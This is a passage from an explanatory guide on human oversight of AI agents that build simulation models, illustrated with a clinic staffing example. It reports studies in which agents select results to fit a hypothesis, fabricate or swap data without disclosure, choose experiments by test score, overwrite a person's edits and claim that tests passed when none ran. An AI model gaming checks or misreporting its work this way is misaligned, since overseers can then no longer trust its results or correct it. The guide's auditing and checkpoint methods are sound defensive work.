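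Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran a similar test on the immigration question with Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (on GPT-5.5), completing 20 runs per agent for each prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies had no detectable effect on the estimates or the conclusions.

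The designs may explain the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models an agent ran, while agents in the other experiment had to pick one after ten rounds of looking at results, which left more room for a preference to affect the result. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared agents with a belief to agents without one, rather than agents with opposite beliefs. The language models differed too, so nobody can yet say which of these differences mattered.

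An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported it rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while the number for Codex rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it drew a different conclusion from them. A manager should therefore compare the conclusion with the full set of results, because an agent could print the clinic's whole table and still write above it that the evidence favours a third nurse.

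### Selection inside automated research systems

An agent can also select results because its developers built it that way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. In the task, a program has to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

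Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, compare versions of it on the second (the validation data) and use the third (the test data) only once, at the end. To find out whether the systems would misuse the test data, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of it. A program developed without the test data could then score at most about 80 or 70 per cent.

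The researchers found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the limit, including three scores of 100 per cent. It had often replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time. The log of one of those runs records a reason for the made-up data (faster training or prototyping) that does not appear in the paper.

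Luo and colleagues then tested how the systems choose which experiment to develop and report. They took sets of five experiments, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores, and reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same experiment. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores in 78.5 per cent of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5 per cent after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82 to 31.5 per cent. It never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but did so in 49 per cent of trials afterwards.

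Choosing a model by its test score inflates the reported result, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it built 20 versions, kept the one that best matched the waits observed in March, and presented the match as evidence of accuracy. A fair test would compare that version with the waits from April, which were not used to choose it.

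A reviewer can detect much of this with the logs and code, but not from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked another language model to look for four faults, including selection by test score, in sets of 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51 per cent of the time with the paper alone, about what guessing would achieve, and 74 per cent of the time with the logs and code as well. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the faults and altered the logs to match, so faults that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find.

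Both systems date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on newer versions, so the percentages may be out of date. But the experiment by Miao and colleagues shows that selection among runs also occurs with a 2026 language model.

### A procedure for the clinic

The scaffold should count all the runs from the log, and a script that fits many models in a loop should print a line for each so that none are missed. The count also has to cover separate sessions, since the manager may have started the agent five times and kept one result. A useful report would list, for example, 20 simulations, of which seven crashed, five tested the code and eight are in the table. If the agent discarded a run because of a bug, the report should identify the bug, and a validator should check whether the versions it kept have the same bug.

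**The selection rule should be stated before anyone sees the results.** For the clinic, the rule could be to use the distribution that best fits the recorded visit lengths, average the wait over 100 seeds, and hire if the average exceeds 20 minutes. The manager or analyst should approve the rule, and ordinary software should apply it.

Letting the agent set its own rule for reaching a conclusion offers little protection. When instructed to find support, Claude Code included an explicit rule in 8 of its 20 plans in the Alizadeh study. Since 18 of the 20 runs ended in support, at least six of the eight with a rule did too. In one run, the agent introduced a new rule afterwards, based on how many estimates pointed in the expected direction.

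Scientists often preregister their studies, which means they publish their rules and plans before they collect data. This works because nobody can adjust a plan to suit data that don't exist yet. The clinic's old records already exist, and an agent can read them in a second, so the log has to show that the plan was written before the agent read them, as it does for decision records.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a similar problem in studies that use language models to label data. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired finding. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher fixes the prompt and the analysis in advance, then runs them on the first suitable language model released afterwards. In two tasks with no real effect, about 73 per cent of the set-ups that produced a false finding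 on one language model failed to produce it on the next. In a preregistered test on a new model, six out of seven such set-ups failed to reproduce the false finding. The clinic can apply the same principle, without waiting for a new language model, by testing the agent's simulation on next month's appointments.

The decision records already identify the choices that could change the decision, and these are the ones to vary. Running every combination soon becomes impractical, since five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 versions. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11 runs but misses combined effects. A reasonable compromise is to change each choice separately, then run all combinations of the few that affect the wait most. The clinic has three important choices with two options each, so it can easily run all eight versions.

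**Report the spread of results, and where the chosen version falls within it.** Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If the reported result is the third highest of 100, *m* is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. A small *m* means that the result is unusual among the analyses someone could reasonably have reported. To estimate *m* for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues had agents with opposing and neutral beliefs generate more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed quality control and review. The whole set cost about $100. When they compared the set with analyses published by human researchers, 13.5 per cent of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent.

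The m-value depends on which agents and prompts produced the alternatives. It is also useless for a short list, because with four versions the smallest possible value is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. An unusual result may also be the right one, for example if only one analyst noticed a data error that affected everyone else's results. A low value therefore doesn't justify rejecting an analysis, but it is a reason to ask why the analyst chose it.

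The discarded results should stay with the model so that whoever builds on it next can see them. The position paper *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that if the published scientific record omits studies that found nothing, AI systems that build on that record can amplify the omission. On a smaller scale, an agent that models a second clinic might copy the exponential version from the first, unaware that three alternatives had led to the opposite conclusion.

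### When there are too many variants

According to Balaji and colleagues, the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that most multiverse analyses don't justify the alternatives they include, and that without careful selection they can become analytic "black holes". For example, someone could add a version of the clinic model in which every visit lasts 20 minutes. Two nurses could then see only 6 of the 10 patients who arrive each hour, so the queue would grow without end. The results would range from 7 minutes to infinity, and the manager would learn nothing. Someone who disliked the original result could add such versions on purpose to make every answer look uncertain.

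This is a good argument against including every variant, but it doesn't justify reporting a single model. Each variant in the table should have a reason and some evidence behind it, and someone who knows the clinic should decide which ones qualify before seeing their results. Equivalent variants should count as one. Balaji and colleagues cite a published procedure in which independent raters judge which analyses are equivalent. Reviewers will disagree about borderline cases, as the experts in the Miao study did, so the record should list the rejected variants and the reasons for rejecting them. Otherwise the choice of variants becomes another hidden way to select results.

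Data can shorten the list further. If the standard deviation of visit lengths turns out to be 5 minutes, the exponential versions are no longer defensible, which leaves four versions with waits of 7.2, 9.2, 14.2 and 20.4 minutes. Only the last supports hiring, and it is so close to the limit that the analyst should use a full simulation instead of the approximation. That version assumes that the clinic will keep training students and that the four missing weeks were normal. The manager can probably check both assumptions herself, so the report to her needs only the four waits and these two assumptions. The rest can go into a file for the validator.

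## Keeping generated models open to human editing

Suppose the clinic's analyst finds that visit lengths have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and wants to replace the exponential distribution in `sim.py`. The model is modifiable if she can find the relevant code, understand it, change it, rerun the model and see the effect, and if the agent's next run keeps her change.

Even a single line of code can be hard to understand. The agent might have written `random.expovariate(0.1)`, where 0.1 is the average number of visits a nurse completes per minute. Someone who wants visits to average 12 minutes and replaces 0.1 with 12 gets visits that average 5 seconds. Experts make this mistake too. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira each built two of their factory test models by hand for comparison, and Pernas-Álvarez entered a mean in a rate field both times.

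The effect of an edit can be hard to see because simulations use random numbers. If arrivals and visit lengths draw on the same random sequence, changing visit lengths from exponential to lognormal may use up more numbers, and all later patients will arrive at different times. The analyst can't tell how much of the change in mean wait comes from her edit and how much from the different arrival times. SimuLean, the simulator in the factory study, gives each element its own sequence for each purpose, so editing one station leaves the random draws of the others unchanged.

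### Three designs

An agent can build a model by writing free-form code, by writing a specification file (a structured, readable description from which software generates the runnable model), or by operating the same modelling program the person uses.

| Design | What the reviewer reads | Where errors hide |
|---|---|---|
| Free code | The whole program | Anywhere, including basic queueing logic that the agent wrote from scratch |
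| Specification file | The file | In the software that generates the model, in unstated defaults, and in whatever the format can't express |
| Shared modelling program | Diagrams, settings and the record of commands | In settings that interact, and in differences between the open model and the saved one |

Free-form code is the cheapest to generate. When agents rebuilt the published welding workshop, a Python version took about 14 minutes and $2, compared with about 100 minutes and $39 in SimuLean. But the Python programs had about 1,000 lines each and stored the workshop's layout only as coordinates, so a plant engineer could not spot a misplaced crane by looking at the model. The clinic model is more manageable at 96 lines. The agent can make it easier to edit by naming every input and defining it once at the top of the file, so that nobody has to change the same number in two places.

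With a specification file, the analyst doesn't need to read Python at all. The clinic's file could look like this, where the mean for arrivals is the time between patients:

```
time_unit: minutes
arrivals:     {distribution: exponential, mean: 6}
nurses:       2
service_time: {distribution: exponential, mean: 10}
replications: 100
```

Somebody writes and tests the generator once, and every later model can use it, but a mistake in the generator then affects every model. For example, Python's lognormal function expects the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the visit length. If the generator instead passed it the mean and standard deviation of the visit length itself, 10 and 5 minutes, visits would have a theoretical average of about 11,000 years. The analyst would notice that, but she might miss an error of a factor of two.

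The format also limits what people can change. The line `nurses: 2` makes it easy to try three nurses, but offers no way to give one of them a later lunch. Agents in the welding study faced a similar trade-off in SimuLean. Three of the six in the first round merged all beds of one kind into a single station with a count, so that an optimiser could vary the number. Their models took about 3 per cent longer per product than the others, and nothing in the models revealed this. (The gap disappeared after the researchers corrected the specification.)

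The agent in *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) specifies models for Simulink, a program in which engineers build models as diagrams of connected blocks. It writes each specification as a Python dictionary, a nested set of names and values that holds the blocks, their key parameters and their connections. In one example, this shortened the description from about 43,000 tokens in Simulink's own format to about 2,700. Software checks the dictionary for faulty wiring, wrong signal types and parameters outside their permitted range before Simulink runs the model.

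Part of the saving comes from discarding the blocks' position and styling. An engineer who had arranged a diagram for colleagues to follow might lose that work if software rebuilt the diagram from the dictionary. SimuAgent may also leave out parameters unrelated to the current task, so a reviewer should still look at the full model.

One of SimuAgent's training methods also tests whether a description of a model is complete. The agent summarises a model, then tries to rebuild it from the summary alone, and the researchers compare the rebuilt model with the original.

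Modelica files are somewhere between code and a specification. Engineers write equations that relate physical quantities, and a translator works out the order in which to solve them, so a reviewer can read the physics directly. But *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) points out that a model can compile and run while still violating the physics or the engineer's requirements.

In the third design, the agent and the modeller work on the same model. SimuLean stores one configuration, and the 3D scene is a view of it. The modeller can open and change any element, and the agent continues from the changed model. The program also lists all the adjustable parameters. There may still be a lot to review, since the workshop models had between 87 and 402 elements and up to 61 rules for how elements react to events.

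*Open Source Tools for AI Supported System Dynamics Modeling & Analysis* presents sd-ai, a platform that connects system dynamics software to language models. Modellers keep their usual workflow and call separate tools to build, explain or criticise a model. Tools with a narrow task, such as documenting variables, are more reliable than tools that generate whole models.

In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026) let an agent work inside a running simulation. Their two simulation engines represent soil as thousands of interacting particles, and a run can take days. The agent can read or change the model during the run, or stop the run. The modeller watches the same model and can type commands at the engine's console. The agent receives these commands with its next tool result.

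### Results on correctness and editing

Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can build and change models correctly, and have hardly tested whether people can edit the results.

| Study and system | Correctness | Who made the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zhao, SimuAgent | A small trained model did better than GPT-4o on a benchmark of 5,300 tasks | The AI |
| Metcalf and Schoenberg, sd-ai | 4 to 8 of 9 tests of adding to a stock-and-flow model, and 0 to 3 of 7 tests of fixing errors | The AI |
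| Wang, Pufibara | 202 of 232 tasks of repairing, generating or tuning Modelica models | The AI |
| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, SimuLean | 16 of 18 attempts (Claude Opus 5.5) and 4 of 9 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) at changing a given model or using one for a decision | The AI |
| Han and colleagues, shared particle engine | 20 of 21 unattended runs matched three laboratory measurements within set tolerances | The AI, apart from two console commands in a separate session |

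In the sd-ai tests, the tools were much better at discussing errors than at fixing them. One tool that only explains what is wrong with a model passed 5 to 7 of its 7 tests, so a modeller may do better to ask for a diagnosis and make the correction herself. Metcalf and Schoenberg also recommend building models through small additions. The sd-ai scores cover seven language models, all of which now have newer versions.

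Pufibara, a scaffold designed for Modelica, passed 202 tasks with each of two language models, while the general-purpose Claude Code passed 185 and 187 with the same two. The comparison was between whole scaffolds, so it doesn't establish which of Pufibara's features helped. GPT-4o is old, so SimuAgent's result is weak evidence about how SimuAgent compares with current language models.

In the welding study, agents helped check a person's model. Three Python versions agreed with one another but gave a time per product about 6 per cent longer than the published expert model did. The researchers traced the gap to the expert model, which assigned certain tasks to the wrong crane. After they corrected that model and the specification, nine new agent-built models came within 0.4 per cent of the corrected version. An analyst could check her own edits in the same way.

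None of these results shows how easily a person can edit an agent's model. Han and colleagues came closest, in a session where the modeller typed two planned commands without telling the agent. One only listed some particles, and the agent noted that it was harmless. The other replaced the model in memory with an earlier one. The agent noticed the replacement and judged that it would not affect the next simulation, because the simulation script first loaded its own starting model. It then checked its earlier results for damage and added a guard to stop a simulation if someone replaced the model during the run.

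This is good behaviour if the person made a mistake. But the agent treated the change as interference, and its next script discarded it. The same script would have discarded a deliberate improvement that the modeller typed into the model in memory. A shared program therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps a person's edits.

The clinic can run its own test in an hour. Someone who has never seen the model makes a small change, such as lengthening a visit, while a colleague records how long it takes and whether the result is right. The colleague then gives the agent an unrelated task and afterwards checks whether the change is still there.

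### How a later run can erase an edit

On 12 March, the analyst changes the service-time line in the specification file:

```
old:  service_time: {distribution: exponential, mean: 10}
new:  service_time: {distribution: lognormal, mean: 10, sd: 5}
```

The mean wait falls from about 23 minutes to about 14, and the advice changes to "do not hire". A week later, the manager asks the agent to report the longest wait as well as the mean. The agent starts a new session, reads the original request, which gives only an average of 10 minutes, and writes the whole file again:

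```
service_time: {distribution: exponential, mean: 10}
```

The new report includes the longest wait, as the manager asked, and a mean wait of 23 minutes. The clinic hires a third nurse because the edit has disappeared.

The analyst can also lose an edit by making it in `sim.py` itself, because the generator will overwrite the file the next time it runs. During a long session, the agent may also overwrite her changes by saving a version of the file that it read before she made them.

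A later step in an automated process can also replace a value that a person approved. *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models* (Golden, Indelicato and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that linked 16 models to study the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts check the parameters before the models run. When one model then calculates a quantity that another needs, such as the oil price, the software overwrites the approved entry with the calculated value and records that it did so.

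Passing a figure from one model to the others keeps them consistent, but an analyst who had deliberately set a different oil price would have to find the replacement in the records. It can also make the models look more certain than they are. In one scenario, four models gave the same 58.3 per cent rise in the oil price, and Golden and colleagues warn that they agreed only because the software had passed the figure along.

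### Protecting an edit

The clinic should edit only the specification file. The generator should write a warning at the top of `sim.py` that any changes there will be lost. The agent should read the current specification file before each task and change only the lines that the task requires.

Version control makes unwanted changes visible. The analyst commits her edit to Git separately, with her name and the reason. After the agent's next run, she checks the changed lines. A request for the longest wait should not change the service time, and in a five-line file she would see such a change immediately. She would be much more likely to miss it if the agent had rewritten a 1,000-line program. In the welding study, after an agent had added scenery to a model's 3D view, the researchers compared exported versions of the model and confirmed that no element of the simulation had changed.

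Git can also combine changes, but it protects the analyst's edit only in some cases. If the agent works on a branch that began before her edit and doesn't change the service-time line, merging the branches keeps her line and adds the agent's work. If the agent starts from her version and rewrites the line, Git treats the rewrite as a newer change and gives no warning. Someone also has to rerun the model after a merge, because nobody has run the combined version yet.

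Locking the line is safer than relying on an instruction such as "do not change the service time", since sd-ai's model-building tools followed the user's instructions in only 6 to 12 of 18 tests. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents propose investments in power plants and storage, but the software applies a limit on carbon emissions in every calculation, and the agents can't relax it. All 40 final plans met the limit. The clinic's scaffold could similarly compare the locked lines before and after each run and reject any version in which they differ. If the agent has a reason to change a locked line, it can propose the change in a decision record.

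Tests can protect the assumption behind a line as well as the line itself. For example:

```
def test_visits_vary_as_recorded():
    # Assumption: visits vary as much as in visits.csv (sd 5 minutes)
    assert abs(simulated_sd - recorded_sd) < 0.5
```

Exponentially distributed visit lengths with a mean of 10 minutes also have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so the regenerated model would fail this test. The agent should be able to run the test but not edit it. Otherwise, it could make the test pass by changing the 0.5 to 6.

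Checking only that a model runs catches few faults. SimuLean's automatic check of this kind stopped none of the 216 agent-built models it was used on, and caught only 4 of 45 faults that the researchers had planted in correct models. The researchers then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One used Little's law, by which the average number of people waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. With 10 patients arriving per hour and an average wait of 14.2 minutes, the clinic model should have about 2.4 patients waiting on average.

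The eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 models that ran but gave wrong answers, and wrongly flagged 21 of 207 valid ones. The researchers already knew the errors when they wrote the checks, so the checks would probably catch fewer new errors. The checks could not detect a misread request, because a model that answers the wrong question can still be consistent. Catching a misread request takes a test based on the request or the data, such as the one for visit lengths.

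An edit also makes earlier results out of date. In Pufibara, the agent writes a ledger that lists each requirement, along with what to measure, under which conditions, and what counts as meeting it. Every simulation result is tied to the exact version of the model that produced it, so when the model changes, the old result stays in the history but no longer counts as evidence that the new version meets the requirement. In the clinic, the 23-minute result would stop counting as soon as the analyst saved her edit, and the agent would have to run the simulation again before giving advice. Because the agent writes the ledger, a person should check that the agent has understood the requirements.

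### Units and sources beside each value

The analyst's line is still incomplete, because a later reader can't see where the 5 came from or why it matters. A fuller entry would be:

```
service_time:
  distribution: lognormal
  mean: 10
  sd: 5
  unit: minutes
  source: visits.csv (hash 90c2), all recorded visits
  set_by: analyst, 12 March
  decision_record: 9
  locked: yes
```

Mistakes with units are common enough to justify the extra lines. In two of the SimuLean attempts, agents read minutes as hours and got a throughput 60 times too low. In three of the soil simulation runs, agents wrote pascals into a column for kilopascals, which are 1,000 times larger, and noticed the error when the sand appeared impossibly strong. In the Hormuz study, one model gave a 15.7 per cent fall in global GDP for the mildest scenario, and a later rerun gave 0.157 per cent. The factor of exactly 100 suggests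 that a percentage was treated as a fraction.

Sometimes an entry should define the quantity as well as give its unit. Both particle engines have a unitless parameter for rolling friction, but they define it differently. For particles of equal size, 0.7 in one engine means the same as 0.35 in the other, so an analyst who copied the number across would double or halve the friction without any error message. SimuLean's time-unit mistakes also passed every automatic check except the comparison with a correct model, so software should convert units or reject mismatches wherever it can.

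### Stopping for a person during the run

At a checkpoint, the scaffold pauses until a person has approved or changed the agent's work. Fixing a mistake at this stage takes less work than correcting a finished model, because one wrong line in a specification can affect every later run, chart and paragraph.

Picault and Goubet (2026), who work for RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid, propose a system for grid studies in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*. A user might ask which limits the grid would exceed if a certain line failed, and a planning agent would break that request into steps. The user would have to validate the plan before other agents carry out any step, including simulations, and again when the study enters a new round of work. The system would also restrict the available tools by role, so that someone who operates the grid can't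 change its structure in the model.

RTE's software can export a study as a standalone Python script for auditors. The script is a copy, so anyone who edits it has to make the same change in the study. Picault and Goubet report only preliminary tests and have not yet run their planned user studies.

Other systems already have mandatory checkpoints. Schmitt and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, adapt a hand-written factory simulation through a fixed sequence of language-model roles, and a person must step in at two points. In each of two industrial cases, they checked the first model against a commercial simulator. The Hormuz system stops after each of three language-model steps: writing the scenarios, extracting the parameters and combining the results. It has no mode that skips these stops.

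Nobody has measured how much the Hormuz checkpoints help. Golden and colleagues say the checkpoints reduce systematic errors in extracting parameters but don't eliminate them. They also say they have not studied those errors formally. With the faster language models, the system repeated a full weekly analysis in seven to nine minutes. If that time includes all three reviews, the analysts can't have examined much.

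People set the inputs and limits for Lee and colleagues' electricity planning agents, which then produce a final plan without human involvement. Plans must pass fixed checks to be accepted. For Brazil in 2035, all four final plans had about 120 gigawatts of wind power and no batteries, while the published national plan has about 50 gigawatts of wind and 6.6 of batteries. The agents' plans passed every check, so they may be sound within their model. But a planner who saw the first proposal could have asked whether the model left out a reason to build batteries, and changed the model before the agents refined the plan.

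A shared engine also lets a person intervene between checkpoints. In another session with the soil simulation, the modeller paused halfway through a run to ask for measurements that the script did not record. The agent took them from the running model, and the simulated curve was identical to the one from an earlier run with the same settings.

For the clinic, the most useful checkpoint is after the agent writes the specification file and before it runs anything. The agent should also list whatever it found unclear in the request. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest this remedy, which takes little effort, but have not tested it. There should be a second checkpoint whenever the agent proposes to change a locked line.

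The analyst needs to be able to edit the file at both points, because an approve-or-reject button would leave the agent to guess what she wants. The scaffold should save the file before and after her edit and have the agent read the new version before it continues. If her change to the service time is missing from the next version, the scaffold can then stop the run before the manager sees another 23-minute wait.

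## Checking the agent's report against the log

When the clinic's agent restored the exponential distribution and erased the analyst's edit, it also sent the manager this self-report:

> I added the longest wait to the report and reran the simulation with 100 seeds. I did not change the appointment data. All tests pass. The mean wait is 23 minutes.

Suppose the log of that run has five entries: the agent rewrote the specification file, changed the script that prints the report, ran the simulation, searched the test file for the word "test", and opened that file. The message omits the change to the specification that altered the advice. It also includes an unsupported claim about a test result, since the agent ran no tests.

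### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in the 5,851 coding sessions described earlier, which contained 355,942 tool calls. They used a small language model to split each self-report into single claims. Of the 20,641 claims, 63 per cent were about actions, 32 per cent about outcomes and 5 per cent about things the agent had not done. They then matched each claim to at most one log entry and calculated:

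omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to) / (all log entries)

In the clinic's log, the claim about the longest wait matches the entry for the changed script. The claims about the rerun and the 23 minutes both match the entry for the simulation run, and the other two claims match no entry. The report therefore refers to two of the five entries, and its omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949 in the 5,115 real sessions that had both a report and a log. Much of this is unavoidable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so omission for a report and session of those sizes is at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93.

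The same researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions behind it, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how well this list matched the log, which they call recoverability. The mean F1 score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match. A short list limits this score too, since four correct actions would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

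A high omission rate is therefore not evidence that an agent is hiding something. It is also a weak warning sign, since the rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. The type of action left out matters more than the number. The clinic's manager needs to know that the agent rewrote the specification, but not that it opened the test file.

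### Reports that follow an abandoned plan

Many agents state a plan before they start, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far the log departed from it:

divergence = 1 − (longest common subsequence of plan and log) / (planned steps)

The longest common subsequence is the largest number of steps that occur in both the plan and the log in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Suppose the clinic's agent planned to download the latest appointments, add the longest wait and run the simulation, but skipped the download. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. That is close to the mean of 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log. Departing from a plan isn't a fault in itself, and developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code after it had done so.

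The self-report may still describe the plan. To measure this, the researchers took the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in order in the log. If the clinic's agent reported all three planned steps, including the download, the result would be 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive number means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

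The median in the real sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the number rose as agents diverged further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Reports were usually closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but were closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. The lengths of the plan, log and report did not explain this.

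The comparison uses only the six types of action, so it can't establish that any particular report was false. The researchers don't know the cause, but they suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that the language model may base its summary on the plan. In either case, a reviewer should look for steps that appear in the plan but not in the log, because the report may describe them as done.

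### How often descriptions contradict the code

Agents also write descriptions for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that someone else has to accept. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of these from five agents. They scored each description from 0 to 1 on three things:

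- whether its length suited the amount of changed code (30 per cent of the score)
- whether the pull request changed the kinds of file that the description mentioned (40 per cent)
- whether the wording suited the type of task, such as fixing a bug (30 per cent)

A description that mentions new tests would lose points if the pull request changed no test files. Descriptions that scored below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent with the code, and 406 pull requests (1.7 per cent) had one. The rate was 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot and 0.4 per cent for Devin.

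The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4 per cent of them, was a described change that was not in the code. Another 22 per cent left out significant changes, and 19 per cent consisted of generic or unfinished text.

The overall rate of 1.7 per cent is a rough estimate. When Gong and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments of 600 pull requests, they found that the scores missed 45 per cent of the inconsistent ones and that about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms. The method also can't detect a description that names the right files but misstates what the code in them does.

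Project maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80 per cent of the others. This association remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the task and the size of the change. The descriptions may not have caused the rejections, however. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted 3.4 per cent of those. The researchers advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of Copilot's may have been unfinished.

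Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the same collection of pull requests, finding that agents' descriptions were at least as close to the code as people's. They used two language models to turn each description and its code into lists of numbers, then compared the lists. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, agents averaged 0.94 with one model and 0.83 with the other, while people averaged 0.93 and 0.78.

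This study included only pull requests that maintainers had accepted, a rule that would have excluded 291 of the 406 highly inconsistent ones. The scores also measure only whether two texts concern the same subject, not whether one describes the other correctly. If a description listed visit lengths as lognormal but the code drew them from an exponential distribution, the two would probably still get a high score.

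Agents seem to be better at describing small changes than large ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' messages about single commits matched the code more closely than people's did (0.72 against 0.68). Agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less closely than people's did (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, but a self-report has to summarise a whole session, which makes it more like a pull request description than a commit message.

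Contradictions can be rare even if omission averages 0.9, because a report can leave out most actions without saying anything false. For example, a report that makes four true statements about 59 actions contradicts nothing and omits at least 55 actions. The studies also compare the text with different records. A pull request contains only the changed code, which doesn't show whether the agent ran its tests, so checking that claim requires the log.

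### Matching each claim to the log

The reviewer first splits the agent's report into claims about actions, outcomes and things it didn't do. Before opening the log, she decides what evidence each claim needs, so that she doesn't settle for a vaguely related entry.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence it needs | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| I added the longest wait to the report | Action | An edit to the report script | The edit |
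| I reran the simulation with 100 seeds | Action | A simulation run that prints 100 results | The run, with 100 results |
| I did not change the appointment data | Not done | No entry that writes to the file, and the same hash before and after | No such entry, and matching hashes |
| All tests pass | Outcome | A successful test run on the final model | A text search |
| The mean wait is 23 minutes | Outcome | That figure in the output of the final model | The figure |

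A reviewer can confirm that the agent took an action by finding the log entry that records it. To confirm a reported outcome, the reviewer must find the action that verified it, which the agent may never have taken. To check claims that something did not happen, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for log entries that touched the named file and accepted the claim if there were none. Comparing the file's hashes from before and after the agent's work also catches changes that the log doesn't name.

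The reviewer should then work from the log back to the report, looking for entries that changed a file, removed data or ended in an error but that no claim refers to. In the clinic's log, this leads to the rewritten specification. A person can do all of this by hand for a typical report of four claims, although a long log takes more time.

The claim about tests comes from a real session. The agent reported "All tests pass", but its log had only twelve actions, all of them file reads or shell commands. Every shell command was a text search through test files, and the agent never started a test runner, the program that executes tests. Such a search can finish without an error and show that tests exist and what they contain, but not whether they pass.

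Other reports in the study had the same fault. One said that the agent had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. Another said that the agent had opened a new pull request, when it had only inspected an existing test run and read some files. Some reports gave totals, such as 62 new tests, that nobody could confirm from the few edits in the log. The researchers don't regard these claims as pure inventions, since the agent may have assumed, without checking, that the work had reached the state it reported.

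An unsupported claim may still be true, so the quickest response is often to do the missing check. With one command, the reviewer can run the clinic's test of how much visit lengths vary. The test fails, which disproves the claim and reveals the lost edit.

### When a test run is not enough

Even if the log contains a test command, the reviewer should check several things before she accepts the outcome.

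1. **At least one test ran.** *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a helper script that could end with "all tests clean" without running any tests. This happened when npm, the program it needed to start them, was missing. The researchers had removed npm on purpose, but a reviewer could face the same message, so she should look for the number of tests in the output.

2. **The tests ran on the final version.** *AgentSWE* (2026) compared reports by agents that build other agents with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received. In one part of the study, six reports were unsupported. Four of them claimed that some code worked, although that code or the path in question had never run in its final form. File hashes make this easy to check, because the hash of the tested file should equal the hash of the delivered one.

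3. **The tests cover the claim.** In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, two tests of database indexes passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables with a certain kind of key, the code stopped before it restored the indexes, and neither test covered that situation. In another case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported that it was done, but it had put the work on a branch that the requested pull request did not use.

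Claims of success deserve the most attention if time is short. In that last study, 69 per cent of the unfaithful claims overstated success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion.

Agents may rarely skip the tests altogether when a project has an obvious set of them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and could read the tool calls of two, Claude Code and Codex. These two ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 cases, across all four agents, in which the final message claimed more than the agent had achieved. It found them partly with tests that the agents had not seen.

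### A lenient checker

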